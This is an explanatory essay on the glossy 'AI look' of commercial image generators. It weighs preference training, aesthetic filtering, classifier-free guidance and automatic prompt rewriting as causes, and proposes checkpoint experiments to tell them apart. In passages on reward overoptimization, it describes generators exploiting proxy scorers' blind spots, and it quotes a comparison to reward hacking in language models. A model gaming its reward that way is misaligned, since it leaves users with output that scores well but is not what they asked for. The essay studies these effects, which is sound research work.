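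Narrow prompt sets probably make some image results look worse than they should. Language-model researchers usually train on a broad range of instructions, but *PRDP* and DDPO used 45 animal names, and Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on 10 prompts from each part of their benchmark. With so few prompts, a generator can find one high-scoring picture for each and gain nothing by learning more. But ReFL also produced over-detailed images when the Pinterest researchers trained it on about 1.5 million prompts, so narrow prompt sets can't be the whole cause.

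On present evidence, the scorers' blind spots explain more of the overoptimization than continuous output does. Adding ArtifactReward, which covers one of those blind spots, made Janus-Pro's images more realistic without changing its type of output.

### Separating the explanations

Researchers could vary how continuous a single generator's outputs are. They would tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, which needs only reward scores, and round every number in the finished latent to one of a few fixed levels before decoding it. Coarser rounding would erase more of the small changes to the latent. It also degrades ordinary images, so each setting would need its own baseline from the untuned model.

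A large image reward model would serve as the gold measure and label pairs of images to train proxies of several sizes. The researchers would then compare gold scores at equal proxy scores, since KL divergence is a poor yardstick across different training methods. The explanations predict different results:

- If continuity matters, finer rounding will cause a larger loss of gold reward at the same proxy score.
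- If access to the gradient matters, switching from Flow-GRPO to reward backpropagation will increase the loss even without rounding.
- If weak scorers are to blame, larger proxies will reduce the loss at every level of rounding.
- If narrow prompts are to blame, moving from 45 prompts to several thousand will reduce it.

To compare images with text, researchers would also tune a language model against a text proxy that predicts its gold model's choices as accurately as the image proxy predicts its own. If the image generator still lost more of its gold reward than the language model, a difference in the proxies' ordinary accuracy could not explain the gap.

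## Whether preference training explains the glossy look of commercial generators

People often complain that commercial image generators give everything the same polished look, with smooth, waxy skin, strong contrast, dramatic light and a centered subject in a symmetrical frame. A blog post, *The rise of opinionated models* (2025), describes images from Midjourney, Gemini and OpenAI's generators as shiny and bright, with too much background blur.

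The clearest attempt to avoid the glossy look is FLUX.1 Krea, which Black Forest Labs released on 31 July 2025 with Krea, a maker of creative tools. According to the announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea* (2025), the model would have no "AI look".

Krea's lead researcher on the project, Sangwu Lee, blames preference training for the look. In a Hacker News discussion, he wrote that preference optimization and reinforcement learning can easily produce perfect anatomy if developers let the model "collapse" to a narrow range of pictures. He gave two examples of this, the slight yellow tint of ChatGPT's images and the glossy, plastic texture of FLUX's, and compared it to reward hacking in language models.

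Lee has trained such generators, but Krea competes with OpenAI, and he gives no sign of knowing how OpenAI trained its model. He is better placed to judge FLUX, because Black Forest Labs gave Krea a version that had not been through post-training (the fine-tuning that follows the main training run).

### From raters' choices to glossy pictures

The usual explanation for the glossy look assumes that raters prefer vivid, polished pictures when they compare two quickly, that the reward model learns this preference, and that training exaggerates it. It also assumes that people who see such pictures every day like them less than the raters did.

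There is good evidence that reward models can learn to favour gloss and that training can exaggerate it. HPSv2 rewards strong colour, and generators trained against it have become oversaturated in controlled experiments. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, Krea found that public preference datasets often introduced other parts of the look, such as symmetry, soft textures and bland composition. However, several of the controlled experiments started from FLUX.1-dev, which already had the look, so they show that reward training can add gloss but not that it caused the gloss in FLUX.1-dev.

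The evidence about raters is thinner. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports that viewing time affects how realistic a generated image seems. But people can recognize a picture as generated and still like it, so realism is not the same as preference. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that FLUX.1 Krea did about as well in human preference tests as the company's closed FLUX1.1 [pro]. FLUX.1 Krea was trained to avoid gloss, so it should have lost if raters strongly favoured gloss, unless it was better in other ways.

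A reward model could also encourage waxy skin even if raters preferred natural skin. CLIP-based scorers lose much of the skin's texture when they shrink a picture. Such a scorer might give waxy and natural skin nearly the same score, and training could then smooth the skin without lowering the reward.

The evidence that people tire of the look is mostly complaints. Lee says the "AI look", which includes plastic skin, was the biggest complaint about the FLUX.1 models. People who post complaints may use generators more than most, or care more about photography. No study appears to have asked the same people to judge pictures at first sight and again after weeks of use.

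### Averaging different tastes

Krea's own explanation doesn't require anyone to change their mind. In its post on FLUX.1 Krea, the company imagines one user who loves fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings, and argues that a model trained on both tastes together will satisfy neither. Some invented scores show how this could happen:

| Picture | Photography fan | Drawing fan | Average |
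|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion photograph | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Minimalist drawing | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Polished compromise | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The compromise has the highest average score, although it is nobody's favourite. Under the standard formula for turning scores into choices, the photography fan picks the compromise over the photograph about 5% of the time and the drawing fan does so about 99% of the time, so it wins 52% of their pooled choices. A reward model trained on those choices would score the compromise only slightly above the photograph, but a generator trained to maximize that score could still produce the compromise every time.

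This argument applies mainly to prompts that leave the style open. If the prompt asks for a minimalist drawing, both users can judge the pictures by that request. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion argued that "a cat reading a book" should produce a realistic cat by default, and that anyone who wants a painting should ask for one.

Krea decided to train on one clear artistic direction instead of an average of different tastes. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), which summarizes Krea's findings, says that fewer than a million top-quality samples were enough for large gains. Mixing tastes brought back simple symmetrical compositions and softened textures.

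FLUX.1 Krea also went through preference training, often in several rounds, according to Lora AI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*. If the model really avoids the glossy look, preference training doesn't always cause that look, and the choice of raters matters a great deal. But Krea first fine-tuned the model on hand-picked images, which may explain much of the result. Lee had also tried using as a reward a classifier that separated AI images from real ones, without much success. He found direct fine-tuning on high-quality realistic images more reliable.

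*The rise of opinionated models* reports an independent comparison of FLUX.1 Krea and OpenAI's generator, using the language model Claude's descriptions of three photographs as prompts. OpenAI's portrait had shiny, smooth skin and heavy background blur, while FLUX.1 Krea's looked more natural. However, the prompt asked for "a soft bokeh effect" (a blurred background), so OpenAI's generator was partly following instructions.

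### Training images

Developers can introduce the glossy look before preference training by using an aesthetic predictor to choose training images. Krea found that the LAION predictor is strongly biased towards pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Suppose 30% of the pictures in a collection have blurred backgrounds, and a filter keeps 20% of those and 10% of the rest. Pictures with blurred backgrounds then make up 46% of the filtered set. The LAION predictor was trained on human ratings, so people's tastes can shape a generator that has never had preference training.

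For its next model, Krea 2, the company used aesthetic filters only to remove extremely poor images. Lee, Millon and colleagues argue in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that such filters can reject a blurry picture even when the blur was an artistic choice.

They also excluded AI-generated images from the main training run, because they found that even a small proportion biased the model's output. In a talk summarized in AI Engineer's *Training Krea 2* (2026), Lee said that training on another model's images can quickly produce attractive results but also copies that model's recognizable look. This could explain how the look spreads between generators, but not how it began. FLUX.1 Krea's fine-tuning data included images from Krea's earlier model, so it probably matters which generator made the images.

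Ordinary online pictures may also contribute, since people tend to upload their best shots and often edit them. In an example from Lee's talk, Krea's captioning model repeatedly left out the white wall behind a painting when describing it, and a generator trained on such captions may add a wall when someone asks for a painting. Similarly, if captions rarely mention retouching, a generator could learn to produce retouched skin by default.

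Krea's two models give mixed evidence on whether preference training causes the glossy look. Krea described the early version of FLUX as free of the "AI look", which suggests that ordinary training images were not enough to cause it. But with Krea 2, high saturation and texture problems were already common before preference training, and fine-tuning on a small set of hand-picked images reduced them. The look may have several parts with different causes, such as saturation from the main training run and plastic skin from later tuning.

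### Classifier-free guidance

Strong guidance can also exaggerate colour and reduce variety without a reward model. If $\epsilon_c$ is the noise prediction with the prompt and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ the one without it, guidance of strength $w$ uses

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+w\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

With $w=1$, this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. With a larger $w$, the sampler roughly draws pictures from

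$$p_w(x\mid c)\ \propto\ p(x)\left(\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^{w}$$

which favours pictures that are much more typical of the prompt than of images in general.

Suppose colour saturation has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across all training pictures, and a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 among sunsets. With $w=7$, the formula gives guided sunsets a mean of 1.75 and a variance of 0.125. Half of the guided sunsets are more saturated than 1.75, a level that only about 14% of the training sunsets reach, and their standard deviation is half that of the training sunsets. Real samplers follow the formula only approximately.

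In this example, guidance exaggerates whatever makes the prompt's images differ from the average picture. A foggy street is less colourful than average, so guidance should make it duller. The formula therefore doesn't explain why unrelated prompts would all get the same gloss. But in practice, strong guidance can push pixel values beyond their normal range, which can oversaturate colours whatever the prompt.

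The effects of guidance and reward training are hard to tell apart in a finished product. Krea ran the reinforcement learning for Krea 2 without guidance, and early in training the unguided pictures became much more like guided ones. The generator had apparently learned to produce some of what guidance normally adds. Developers can also train a model to imitate guided predictions directly, as Black Forest Labs did with the early version of FLUX that it gave Krea. Setting $w=1$ in such a model doesn't remove the guidance effects built into its weights.

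### Prompt rewriting

Many services rewrite the user's prompt before the image generator receives it. ChatGPT, for example, used GPT-4 to expand short requests to DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator at the time. *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI* (2025), by Kehan Sheng and colleagues, measured how this rewriting affected pictures of farms.

When the generator could rewrite the prompt "A dairy farm.", every picture showed cows grazing on pasture. With an added instruction to leave the prompt unchanged, 60% of the pictures showed cows indoors, feeding through barriers. For pig farms, 99% of the pictures made with rewriting were set outdoors, while 96% of those made without it showed pigs indoors.

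IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* gives more figures from the 4,800-image study. With rewriting, 94% of dairy pictures showed pasture, even though some prompts asked what most farms look like. Without it, 4% of pictures of American dairy farms showed pasture, close to the actual share of US lactating cows on pasture, which is under 3%. The 4% covers only American farms, so the results for the prompt "A dairy farm." make a fairer comparison.

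The image generator was the same in both conditions, so the added words caused the change. Sheng and colleagues measured what the pictures showed, not how glossy they looked. But one rewritten prompt included the phrase "lush, green grass under a clear blue sky", which would probably also make a picture brighter.

*Human asymmetries in AI art* used a similar instruction to stop DALL-E 3 from rewriting prompts, but the system still frequently changed them. Anyone testing the generator separately from the prompt rewriter therefore needs to check the final prompt behind each picture.

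Automatic prompt rewriting can also work against what users want. In a University of California, Berkeley experiment with 1,891 participants, it cut DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by nearly 58%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds*.

Reward training can also affect the language model that rewrites prompts for an image generator. Krea trained one to expand prompts and rewarded it partly for the quality of the resulting images. Lee and colleagues at Krea warn that such a model can learn a single safe, high-scoring style. To prevent this, they added a reward for visual variety among the images made from each prompt. When they reduced its weight too far, the images quickly became less varied. Preference rewards can therefore produce a stock look even when the image generator has not changed.

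### What developers disclose

Several developers describe their preference training in some detail. *HunyuanImage 3.0 uses reinforcement learning and thinking tokens to better understand prompts* reports that the model was trained with direct preference optimization, then with reinforcement learning against unnamed reward models to make its images more pleasing. Krea 2 went through two rounds of preference optimization, the second based only on in-house human choices. It then went through reinforcement learning, with rewards for aesthetics, prompt adherence, text rendering and absence of structural faults.

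These accounts show that preference training is common, but not that it causes the glossy look. Krea's report describes a different kind of damage. Preference optimization is supposed to make the chosen picture in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, but in Krea's runs both often became less likely, at different rates. The model drifted from its original training distribution, and high-frequency artifacts appeared late in training. Krea changed the training loss to reduce the drift.

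When OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, some users complained about grain and noise rather than the smoothness usually associated with the glossy look. For TechRadar's *The noise patterns are awful*, Eric Hal Schwartz tested four scenes and asked for smooth gradients without visual noise. He found fine grain in a twilight sky behind an owl and on a plain studio background. The owl itself lacked the plastic quality of older AI wildlife pictures.

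The grain could be a side effect of preference training, like Krea's high-frequency artifacts, or OpenAI may have tried too hard to avoid plastic skin. The decoder or the training images could also be responsible. If preference training can produce both waxy skin and gritty skies, a picture's appearance is weak evidence of how developers trained the model.

### Comparing checkpoints

Outsiders can't determine which training stage gave ChatGPT or Midjourney pictures their look, because the companies haven't released the earlier versions of those models. They can learn more about Krea 2, because Krea has published both Krea 2 RAW, the model after its main training run, and a Turbo version. But Turbo is also distilled to work in fewer steps, and Krea's distillation builds guidance into the weights, so a difference between RAW and Turbo would reflect several changes at once.

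Developers could isolate the effect of preference training by comparing checkpoints saved immediately before and after each training stage. They would give every checkpoint the same prompts and starting noise, with prompt rewriting turned off, and repeat the test with and without guidance. They would measure saturation, contrast, background blur, skin texture and symmetry separately, since these may have different causes.

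| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The look is present after the main training run, even without guidance | Training images or their captions |
| It appears in that model only when guidance is on | Guidance |
| It appears after fine-tuning on selected images | The choice of those images |
| It appears during preference training | The preference data, the reward model or the training method |
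| It appears only when rewriting is turned back on | The rewritten prompts |

If the glossy look appeared during preference training, the developer could repeat that stage with choices from raters who share the same taste. A large drop in gloss would support Krea's view that averaging different tastes causes it.

Testing whether people tire of the look would still require human ratings. Participants could choose between pictures from the two checkpoints after looking at them for a few seconds, then use both generators for several weeks without knowing which is which, and choose again. If they preferred the later checkpoint at first and the earlier one after regular use, quick comparisons would be a poor guide to what people want from a generator.
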